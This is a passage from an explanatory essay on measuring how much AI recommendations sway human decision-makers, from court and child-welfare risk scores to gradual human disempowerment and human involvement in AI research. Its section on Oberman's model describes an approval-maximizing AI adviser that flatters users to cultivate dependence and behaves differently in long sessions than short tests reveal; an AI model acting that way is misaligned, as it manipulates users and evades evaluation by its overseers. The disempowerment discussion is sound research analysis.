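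The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored previously, and this makes the effect of the recommendation harder to isolate. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation itself had an effect of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

The Dane County trial measured a different quantity, the combined effect of the scores, the recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record, because the printout contained all three. The Kentucky study isolates the recommendation, but it has no group of judges without a risk tool. It also assumes that nothing else changed in June 2011 for low- and moderate-risk defendants alone. Albright removed offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, but a natural experiment cannot fully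 rule out such changes.

The Kentucky case also makes it easier to identify Dahl's actor. About 90 percent of defendants scored below the 14-point cutoff, so the law recommended leniency far more often than judges had been granting it. Albright calculated that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The predictions would have been the same with either cutoff. The legislature chose the cutoff, so the power over judges that the study detects is mostly the legislature's.

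### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child welfare hotline in August 2016. Workers who took calls about possible abuse or neglect saw a number from 1 to 20 and decided whether to "screen in" the report, or send it for investigation. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

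The county later found that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of the real values. As a result, the software sometimes scored a family with a long record as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the workers saw. The workers' decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

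Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 19, but the correct scores are 19 and 11. If workers screen in the first family more often, they must be using something besides the displayed score, such as the call itself or the family's file. The comparison identifies their ability to detect errors but not p2, because workers who see a wrong score may still be partly influenced by it.

The opposite comparison would come closer to Dahl's question. It would compare two families with a correct score of 11, one of which was displayed as 19 because of the fault. If the families are otherwise alike, any difference in how workers treat them is due to the displayed number. But they may not be alike, because a false zero makes a difference only for families whose true value isn't zero, so the fault mainly affected families with particular kinds of records. Most of the distortions were also small,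 so few cases resemble this example.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of Maryland courts, where people had made errors in sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offenses but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh, so the same adviser can evidently have more influence in one direction than in the other.

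### A reviewer who has used the tool for years

All of these comparisons treat p2 as a fixed fact about the person deciding. But years of working with an AI system may have changed how a reviewer decides, and hiding today's recommendation would not undo that change.

Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects that a single comparison runs together. They define them by the quality of the results, such as whether patients receive the right diagnosis, but the same definitions work for agreement rates. Suppose a group of reviewers would agree with a system at these rates:

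| What the reviewer has experienced | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|
| Has never seen its recommendations | 0.70 |
| Sees a recommendation for the first time | 0.80 |
| Sees a recommendation after long use | 0.95 |
| Decides without the tool after long use | 0.85 |

The four effects are differences between these rates:

| Effect | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: seeing advice for the first time | 0.80 − 0.70 | 0.10 |
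| Habituation: growing used to the advice | 0.95 − 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Global: long use compared with no use at all | 0.95 − 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Skilling: what remains when the tool is gone | 0.85 − 0.70 | 0.15 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. Suppose an office that has used the tool for years starts to hide half of the recommendations. Its reviewers agree with 95 percent of the recommendations they see and 85 percent of those they don't, so the experiment gives an immediate effect of M = 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. If the global effect is 0.25, the other 0.15 is habituation. The experiment misses it because it is already part of the 85 percent, which is treated as the reviewers' own judgment.

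A's earlier influence has already changed what B would "otherwise" do, which is the baseline in Dahl's definition. In the same way, the British public's earlier influence led officials to avoid unpopular treaties even while the public was quiet.

Both 0.10 and 0.25 are valid, but for different questions. An office should use 0.10 to estimate what would happen if the software failed tomorrow, because its experienced reviewers would be deciding, and 0.25 to estimate how much the software has changed its decisions since it arrived. Using 0.10 for the second question would leave out more than half of the software's influence.

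A skilling effect on agreement does not show whether the reviewers have become better or worse. They may have learned from the system to notice important facts, or they may have picked up its errors. To distinguish these, Wang and Baiocchi compare the quality of results from people who have lost the tool with that from people who never had it. Those who lost the tool have gained skill if their results are better and lost skill if they are worse.

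Some evidence, from social media rather than offices, suggests that switching a system off does not undo the effect of switching it on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect.

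A possible reason, according to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts. If they still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off, their chronological feed is no longer the one they started with. The platforms and years also differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Why a new tool does not solve the problem

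Starting the experiment on the day the tool arrives does not keep the baseline from moving if a computer randomly decides, case by case, whether to show the recommendation. Every reviewer sees about half of the recommendations and begins to get used to them, so the experiment has neither unexposed reviewers nor reviewers as accustomed to the tool as they would be with full use.

Wang and Baiocchi work out the consequences in a simple model of growing automation bias. In it, a reviewer's agreement with visible advice rises with the share of recent cases in which she saw a recommendation. With the figures above, a reviewer who sees half of the recommendations eventually agrees with a visible one at a rate of

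0.70 + 0.10 + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.875.

In the model, her unaided agreement stays at 0.70, so the experiment measures a difference of 0.175 instead of 0.25. Running the experiment for another year would not help, because she would still see only half of the recommendations. If her unaided agreement instead rises by half of the 0.15 skilling effect, to 0.775, the measured difference falls to 0.10.

The experiment can also overstate how much attention people pay to the tool once they see every alert. Reviewers who keep seeing bad alerts may learn to ignore them, and someone who sees only half of the alerts will take longer to do so.

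In the Dane County and Utah trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the assessment, so seeing a recommendation in one case could have affected their decisions in others. Imai and colleagues assumed that it did not. They tested for such spillovers in Dane County and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them. If judges learned from the printouts to weigh a defendant's record more like the tool does, they would also have agreed more often with hidden recommendations, and the estimate of 5.6 points would be too low.

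Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, used the Dane County data to simulate several judges with different biases. Wang and Baiocchi credit them with showing how these biases, along with trial design and spillovers between cases, can distort a trial's estimate of the average effect.

Few researchers check whether the effect of algorithmic assistance changes with repeated exposure or lingers after the assistance ends. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of such assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of the trials (18.6 percent) examined either question, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. An AI tool did the searching and screening, and one of the two researchers corrected its entries by hand, so the exact count may be off, but only a very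 large error would change the conclusion.

### Starting and stopping at different times

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each reviewer a schedule of access to the tool, instead of assigning recommendations case by case. Some reviewers have the tool throughout the trial and some never have it. Others start without it and receive it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Wang and Baiocchi call this design a "stepped double wedge" because a chart of who has the tool over time shows one staircase where reviewers gain it and another where they lose it.

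Suppose such a trial has reached its sixth month. In the example, the rate would be 0.95 for reviewers who have had the tool from the beginning, 0.70 for those who have not yet had it, 0.80 for those who receive it that month, and 0.85 for those who have just lost it. Because all four groups are deciding cases in the same month, a change in the law or in the mix of applicants should affect them about equally.

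But the design needs many decision-makers. A trial with six periods has 12 histories, so it requires at least 12 decision-makers, and with only one per history, a single unusual person could distort the result. Wang and Baiocchi compared their design with case-by-case coin tosses in simulations of growing automation bias. When habituation could raise agreement by 20 percentage points, their design estimated the global effect more accurately once a trial had about 175 decision-makers, but it needed about 3,700 when habituation could raise agreement by only 5 points. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

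For a court with a handful of judges, the case-by-case method may therefore be the better choice despite its bias, as long as nobody presents its result as the full effect of the tool. Offices also have to keep the groups apart. A reviewer who has never used the system can still pick up its patterns of recommendation from a colleague, so it may be necessary to assign whole offices to one group or the other. The method also assumes that the system stays the same during the trial, which excludes software that keeps learning from its reviewers.

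### Advice that informs and advice that sways

M can be large even when the reviewer has used her own judgment. The system may have pointed out a missing document that she would have overlooked, giving her an excellent reason to change her mind. Dahl's measure counts a change made for a good reason the same as any other. M would be about the same for a policeman who tells drivers that the bridge ahead has collapsed as for one who simply waves them to the left, because both change the drivers' route.

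Albright's study offers some help in separating the two kinds of influence. She looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Judges presumably knew without a tool that these people were low risk, so they learned almost nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. The rate of bail without money nevertheless rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the recommendation changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake. The public can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well outside. In McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, an account of the research for general readers, Albright explains that after the law some of the blame for a lenient decision could fall on the legislature. A judge could therefore decide differently without changing their prediction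 about the defendant. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence better than the idea that the recommendation merely conveyed information. But the data do not include judges' reasons, and some may have followed the recommendation because they thought a state law deserved respect.

An office could separate the effect of the system's information from the effect of its recommendation by dividing cases into three groups. Reviewers would see nothing from the system in the first group, its facts and prediction in the second, and its facts, prediction and recommendation in the third. If their rates of agreement with the recommendation were 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95, the information would account for 0.12 of the total effect of 0.25 and the recommendation for the other 0.13. The separation is imperfect because a recommendation can also convey information. A reviewer may reasonably infer from "refuse"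 that the system has found something serious.

### When an office cannot hide the advice

Withholding a recommendation is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, as in Dane County. The tool there had no measurable effect on crime, missed court dates or days in jail, so the defendants in the group without it do not seem to have lost much. Hiding an alert that reliably detects strokes would be much harder to defend. Withholding is also difficult if an office has promised the public that staff consult the system in every case, or if its reviewers cannot work without the summary that comes with the recommendation.

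Hiding fewer recommendations reduces the harm. If an office hides 500 recommendations out of 10,000, it can still estimate M to within about four percentage points, which is enough to tell 0.25 from 0. It could hide recommendations only in cases where an error is easy to reverse, but it would then learn about the system's influence only in those cases. Reviewers will also notice when a recommendation is missing. If they take extra care as a result, p2 will reflect more careful reviewing than the office would have had if it had never bought the system.

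The office can record the reviewer's own judgment before showing her the advice, so it does not have to withhold the advice from anyone. This also gives it two answers for the same case, which random display cannot. If she first disagrees with the system in 300 of 1,000 cases and then switches in 250 of them, the office knows which 250 changed and can check whether the changes were improvements. It can also count contrarian decisions, in which she first agrees with the system and then decides against its advice.

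But the procedure alters what it measures. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. If the reviewer switches in only 150 cases instead of 250, her final agreement is 0.85, and the office will find an influence of 0.15 where its ordinary procedure would have produced 0.25. The procedure can also overstate the influence. If she knows the system's answer will appear in a moment, she may enter the first thing that comes to mind, and some of her later switches will only replace a careless guess with the decision she would have reached alone.

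An office can test whether giving a first answer before seeing the recommendation makes a decision-maker stubborn by requiring that answer in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions. If she agrees with the system in 95 percent of ordinary cases but 85 percent of those with a first answer, the extra step has weakened the system's influence. Some offices may keep the step for that reason. Laboratory evidence on this procedure is of limited help because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices rather than people experienced in the work.

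The baseline has also shifted in the first answers of someone who has used the system for years. Before seeing any advice, she may now give 850 answers out of 1,000 that match the system's recommendations, when she would once have given 700. New employees might still match 700 times, but they learn the job from colleagues who are used to the system.

The easiest protection is to run the system silently for a few months before anyone sees its output. Reviewers don't lose a tool they already have, and the office records how often their decisions match the recommendations before they have seen any. Comparing that rate with the rate a year after launch gives weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the applications or the rules may have changed. But an office that skips the silent run will later find it very hard to recover the baseline rate of 0.70.

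## From single decisions to collective human influence

If an office records its reviewers' unaided decisions before it launches an AI system, it can later estimate how much the system has changed their decisions. That estimate covers only one office and one kind of decision, while much of the concern about AI is about how much influence people as a whole will keep over an economy or a state once AI systems do most of the work in it.

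*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of this influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states cannot run without human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and it depends on officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. If AI systems supply the revenue, the administration and the security forces, the government loses these reasons to look after people, even if it still holds elections. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Companies and governments would replace people because their competitors were doing so, and the loss of influence could be permanent.

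Much of humans' collective influence works through anticipated reactions. For example, a government may not propose a hated tax because it fears unrest. If AI-run police removed that fear, the public would immediately lose influence, but no record would show the loss until the government proposed the tax.

### Who decides and who makes a difference

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for tracking disempowerment, although they admit that researchers lack external reference points for judging how well such large systems serve people. Their main suggestions are of several kinds:

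| Area | Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of national income, and a separate share for AI | who gets paid |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | who decides |
| Economy | Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | who decides |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made primarily by humans | who produces |
| Culture | AI systems' ability to influence people's emotions and write persuasively | a counterfactual, if researchers compare people who did and did not see the output |
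| State | Complexity of legislation | a stand-in for whether people can understand it |
| State | Role of AI in legal processes, policy and security | who decides |
| State | Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes | a counterfactual |

Labor's share of income in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. In Dahl's terms, this income is a base of power, a resource that people can use to influence others. A sharp fall in labor's share would therefore be a reason to expect people to have less influence, but it would not measure how much influence they had lost.

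Counting who makes each decision can even rank companies in the wrong order by human influence. Suppose an AI system makes 90 percent of one company's purchasing decisions, but when the owners want to stop buying from a polluting supplier, the orders stop the same day. At another company, managers sign every purchasing decision but accept whatever the software proposes, and the owners' instruction to drop the supplier has no effect. The owners have far more influence at the first company, although AI makes most of the decisions there and, formally, none at the second.

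In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about whole societies. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Measuring how effective democratic mechanisms are requires comparing what a government does with what it would otherwise do. Taken literally, that means comparing a country with the same country minus its people, which is impossible. Nagel's definition helps because it compares what happens when A wants one thing with what happens when A wants another. A researcher could examine whether pollution limits become stricter when public support for them rises from 40 to 60 percent, and whether this response has weakened since officials began drafting rules with AI. This would be difficult. Enns had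 two decades of survey questions and no AI to account for, and still concluded that the data could not establish which income group officials follow.

Measuring people's satisfaction with the results would be easier but would not show how much influence they had over them. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well a system satisfies what people want, which includes what Barry calls luck. They describe a possible economy that keeps growing and leaves people wealthy while people's part in its decisions shrinks. People might be content with it as long as its AI systems happened to supply what they wanted.

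### The actor behind a recommendation

To say that people are losing influence to AI is to treat the AI system as Dahl's A. Dahl would not have allowed this, because he limited power to relations among people and their organizations. The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from Dahl's definition in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) but is willing to count some software as an actor.

Lazar treats a system that applies preprogrammed rules as a tool, and he assigns the power to the people who put it in place. He also assigns the power over a more complicated system's effects to its designers or deployers if they effectively control it. But a system might hold power itself if it learned its own behavior and works at a speed and scale beyond their control. As a rough test, he says A has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A.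 He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users, and that they need not be conscious or morally responsible to have it.

The Home Office's rule-based list of cases is plainly a tool by this test. The chatbots are a less clear case than Lazar suggests. A developer cannot foresee each answer, but it can retrain or withdraw the model, so whether the developer has effective control depends on whether the question is about a single conversation or the model's general behavior.

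The choice of actor matters because the same log can support different claims about power. Suppose a housing office uses an AI system on 1,000 applications, and an experiment with hidden recommendations shows that the system turned 250 approvals into refusals. Of these refusals, 150 result from a strict cutoff that a minister ordered. The other 100 result from a pattern in the developer's training data that makes the system mark down applicants who have moved often, although nobody at the company intended this.

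| Who holds the power | What would otherwise have happened | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Reviewers decide without its recommendations | 250 |
| The office that deployed it | The office does not use the system | 250 |
| The developer | The developer removes the pattern from the training data | 100 |
| The minister, using the system as a means | The minister does not order the strict cutoff | 150 |

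The log contains only recommendations and decisions, so it cannot show which row is correct. The figures also overlap, so they add up to 750, three times the number of decisions that changed.

We can call the system a means and still call the office or the developer the actor, because any actor needs some means. But that doesn't settle whose means the system is. It may carry out the wishes of someone who neither built nor installed it, like the minister here or the Kentucky legislators who chose the cutoff for judges' recommendations.

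Dahl's 1957 measure ignores intent, so the 100 unintended refusals count toward the developer's power. His 1976 definition requires A's preferences to lead to the change, and no person preferred these refusals. Under that definition, either nobody had power over the reviewers in those 100 cases or the system itself had a preference. Saying that the system had a preference is a much stronger claim than saying that its output changed the reviewers' decisions.

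Treating a human or an organization as A is more useful for assigning responsibility, since a court can order a minister or a company to act differently. Treating the system as A is convenient for predicting what would happen if the office switched it off, and becomes more reasonable as human control weakens. The office can test its control by instructing the system to stop penalizing frequent moves. If the 100 refusals disappear, the office controls that part of the system's behavior. If they continue despite repeated attempts to correct them, its control is weaker. Weak control is not enough to show that the system has power, since a broken thermostat also doesn't respond to its owner's adjustments and nobody would say it has power over the household.

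### When an adviser gains from being relied on

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the mathematician Adam Oberman treats an AI adviser as an actor from the start. The central quantity in his model is ε (epsilon), the probability that a person does what the adviser recommends in a given round. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done with no adviser. The baseline is the course of events with no adviser.

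Oberman defines the adviser's power as the furthest any series of messages could move the person's course from this baseline, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. In a single round, this power is at most ε, and it equals ε whenever the adviser can recommend something the person would not have done. He equates this with Dahl's definition, with ε as the "extent."

The match with Dahl's measure, M, is looser than that suggests, because M measures how much the advice changed decisions, while Oberman's measure, ε, describes how much it could change them. For the reviewer who would agree with 700 of 1,000 recommendations on her own and who defers on 250 of the other 300, M is 0.25. But ε is about 0.83, or 250 out of 300, if she would have deferred at the same rate had the advice also gone against her judgment in the other 700 cases. In the model, an adviser that began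 recommending the opposite of what she wanted in every case would change 83 percent of her decisions. A real reviewer would probably notice and trust it less.

At the other extreme, an adviser that always recommends what the person already meant to do has an M of 0, however large ε is. Oberman would still say that the person has lost power, because he measures power by what a person can secure no matter what the adviser says. This falls as ε rises, even if the adviser is entirely benevolent, because the person could not resist if the adviser changed.

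Reliance grows with use in the model and fades without it:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round, and η is how strongly a message builds new reliance. If ε is 0.20, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.10, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27. If every message builds reliance this strongly, ε rises toward η/(η + δ), which is two-thirds.

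The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages dependence, perhaps through flattery. The less helpful answer gets less approval now, but a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates its later answers more highly. Encouraging dependence can therefore bring the adviser more approval in total if the relationship lasts long enough.

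In Oberman's example, one such message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round. The adviser values each round at 95 percent of the one before, and ε returns to 0 when the session ends. If the adviser sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the approval gained over the 14 later rounds is worth about 0.097 units, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gain is worth about 0.102 units. An adviser that maximizes approval therefore cultivates reliance only in the longer session.

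The number 16 follows from the figures Oberman chose and has no special meaning for real chatbots. More generally, an adviser with an unchanged goal can behave differently once relationships become long, so a test in short sessions could miss the change. With no reset and no fading, the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed about 47 percent of its advice, and then stop. If it valued each round at 99 percent of the one before, it would continue until the user followed about 90 percent.

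These results depend on assumptions that would need evidence. Approval has to rise with reliance, and the adviser has to find the policy that earns the most approval, which real training may not achieve. The adviser must also be able to recommend anything the person might have done without it. Otherwise, more reliance could reduce its power. This is easy for a chatbot but not for a tool with a short list of recommendations.

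The model also leaves out the most ordinary way of using advice, which is to draw inferences from it. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but in the model she either obeys or carries on as if she had heard nothing. Her wants and her ability to find her own way never change, so the model lacks the shifting baseline that complicates experiments in offices. It also uses a single number for all her reliance, although she might trust an adviser about roads and ignore it about medicine. Oberman acknowledges these limits and adds that his guarantees apply to one relationship, not to a society. An institution meant to limit people's reliance on AI would itself consist of people who use it.

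### From many decisions to one result

Lazar points out that a tiny influence over each person can be a large influence over all of them together. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and an AI adviser persuades two in every 1,000 supporters of one candidate to switch. Its M over each of that candidate's supporters is only 0.002, but 10,000 people switch and the other candidate wins by 20,000 votes. If the election had stood at 60 to 40, the same influence over the same number of people would not have changed the result.

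Human influence over AI systems is just as hard to total. Suppose caseworkers across a country override 5,000 AI recommendations in a year, each about a $200 payment, and the legislature vetoes one $2 billion budget item that an AI system proposed. The caseworkers are ahead by 5,000 to 1 if we count decisions, but the legislature is ahead by 2,000 to 1 if we count money. Dahl thought that which cases are comparable depends on the researcher's purpose, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would give a natural way to weigh these two against each other.

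Sienicki and Sienicki face the same obstacle when they describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They write the gap as one minus the other, but note that neither has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only shorthand.

A low number of disagreements can also result from filtering at an earlier stage. Suppose a city receives 2,000 proposals for small public works, and software sends the 20 it ranks highest to the council, which rejects five. The council never saw the other 1,980, so its 25 percent rejection rate can make it look more independent than it is. City clerks could test the filter by adding 20 discarded proposals, chosen at random and unmarked, to the council's list. If the council approves ten of them, it would probably have accepted roughly half of what the software discarded, and the software had a good deal of influence over what the city built.

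Caseworkers may override many recommendations without moving policy in any direction. Suppose they override 5 percent of all recommendations, half to approve an applicant and half to refuse one. They change the result for many applicants, perhaps rightly, but the overall approval rate stays where the system would have put it.

Lazar distinguishes groups, such as companies, which have internal rules for membership or for making decisions, from aggregates, such as the users of Facebook, which have none. Humanity as a whole is closer to an aggregate, but an aggregate can still have influence. Coffee drinkers never vote on the size of the harvest, yet if millions of them switch to tea, farmers will grow less coffee. Kulveit and colleagues think that most human influence over the economy works through ordinary buying and working. A researcher would measure this influence by looking at how production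 responds to changes in demand, since there is no contest to record.

Voting rules do not guarantee a common will either. Suppose a council has three equal factions. The first ranks roads first, then parks, then housing. The second ranks parks, then housing, then roads, and the third ranks housing, then roads, then parks. Two-thirds of the council prefer roads to parks, two-thirds prefer parks to housing, and two-thirds prefer housing to roads. An AI system that sets the order of the votes could get any of the three adopted by majority vote. No council member would have overridden anything, and the council would have no single collective preference to compare the result with.

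### Human involvement in 88 percent of code changes

Technology companies have begun to publish figures that look like measures of human influence over AI. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's own safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, but it does find that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

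The word "needed" implies that without a human, these changes would have turned out worse or not happened. But the 88 percent is the share of changes that involved a human. It could include both a change where an engineer redesigned the code and one where an engineer answered a single question from the agent, much as a count of those who took part in a New Haven decision could include everyone who attended a meeting.

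The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review. This is compatible with the 88 percent, since an AI system can write a change that a human steers. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports how much of the work Claude leads, rather than how much it writes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting several hours, though the company still described humans as central to AI development. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much influence humans have left.

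Google DeepMind could turn its figure into a measure of influence by comparing the same work with and without people. It could draw a random sample of planned code changes and have agents attempt each one twice, in separate copies of the software, once with the usual human help and once alone. Suppose humans take part in 88 of 100 changes. For those 88, suppose the agents working alone produce an equivalent result in 50, a different but working result in 20, and a failure in 18. Human involvement would then have made a difference in 38 of the 100 changes.

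Copying the software removes part of the problem Holland described, because both versions start from the same point. But agents vary from one run to the next, so the laboratory would also need to run some changes twice without human help. If the two unaided runs often differ, some of the 38 differences are due to chance.

The result would still cover only code changes. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Google DeepMind's agents now control part of its computing budget and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. The laboratory has not disclosed the size of that share. A decision about which experiment to run could easily matter more than a thousand code changes, but a count of code changes would omit it.

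Measuring human participation is also different from measuring progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This appears to depart from the October finding, and circumstances may have changed since then, but the two could also be compatible. AI could contribute much of the progress without making it faster than before, and humans could take part in nearly every change while the agents' share of the work grew.

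The humans in the 88 percent work on Google DeepMind's code. They could keep complete control of that code while everyone else had no influence over what the laboratory builds.

### Separate measures for separate scopes

Dahl wanted any statement about power to specify its scope, and the case for doing so is stronger for humanity than it was for senators. A single index of human influence would have to combine benefit payments, budgets, purchases and code, with weights that no observation can supply. A set of separate measures avoids this, provided that each one names the actor, the response and the comparison:

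| Scope | Actor | Response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | office that runs the AI system | caseworkers' decisions | recommendations shown or hidden at random |
| City projects | office that runs the ranking software | council's choices | lists with and without randomly added discards |
| National policy | voters | laws adopted | before and after public opinion shifts |
| Consumer goods | buyers | what companies produce | before and after demand shifts |
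| AI development | laboratory staff | code and experiments | agents with and without human help |
| Taking back control | legislature | agency's work continues without AI | planned trial shutdowns |

The comparisons differ in quality. An office can randomize whether recommendations are displayed. The figure for national policy would remain open to confounding, because nobody can randomize public opinion. Reporting the measures separately makes it clear which ones are based on weaker evidence.

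Sometimes the set of measures would support an overall conclusion without any weights. If human influence fell on every measure between two years, we could say it had fallen across the scopes measured. But if it fell for benefit claims and rose for national policy, the overall answer would depend on how much one cares about each. Oberman uses a similar idea to compare people's options. Someone wealthy but housebound and someone poor but mobile each have an advantage the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other.

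Kulveit and colleagues supply the best objection to measuring each scope separately. They expect losses in one area to spread to others, as when companies that have grown rich from AI use the money to change the law. Each measure might look tolerable while the effects of one area on another were getting worse. They therefore recommend also tracking AI's part in activities such as lobbying, which turn economic power into political power. This requires more measures, but not a common scale.

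A long list also makes it easy for a government or company to wait for the figures and then publish only those that suggest humans are still in charge. Whoever reports the figures should settle the list in advance, for the same reason that Dahl wanted investigators to name the members of a ruling elite before counting how often they won.
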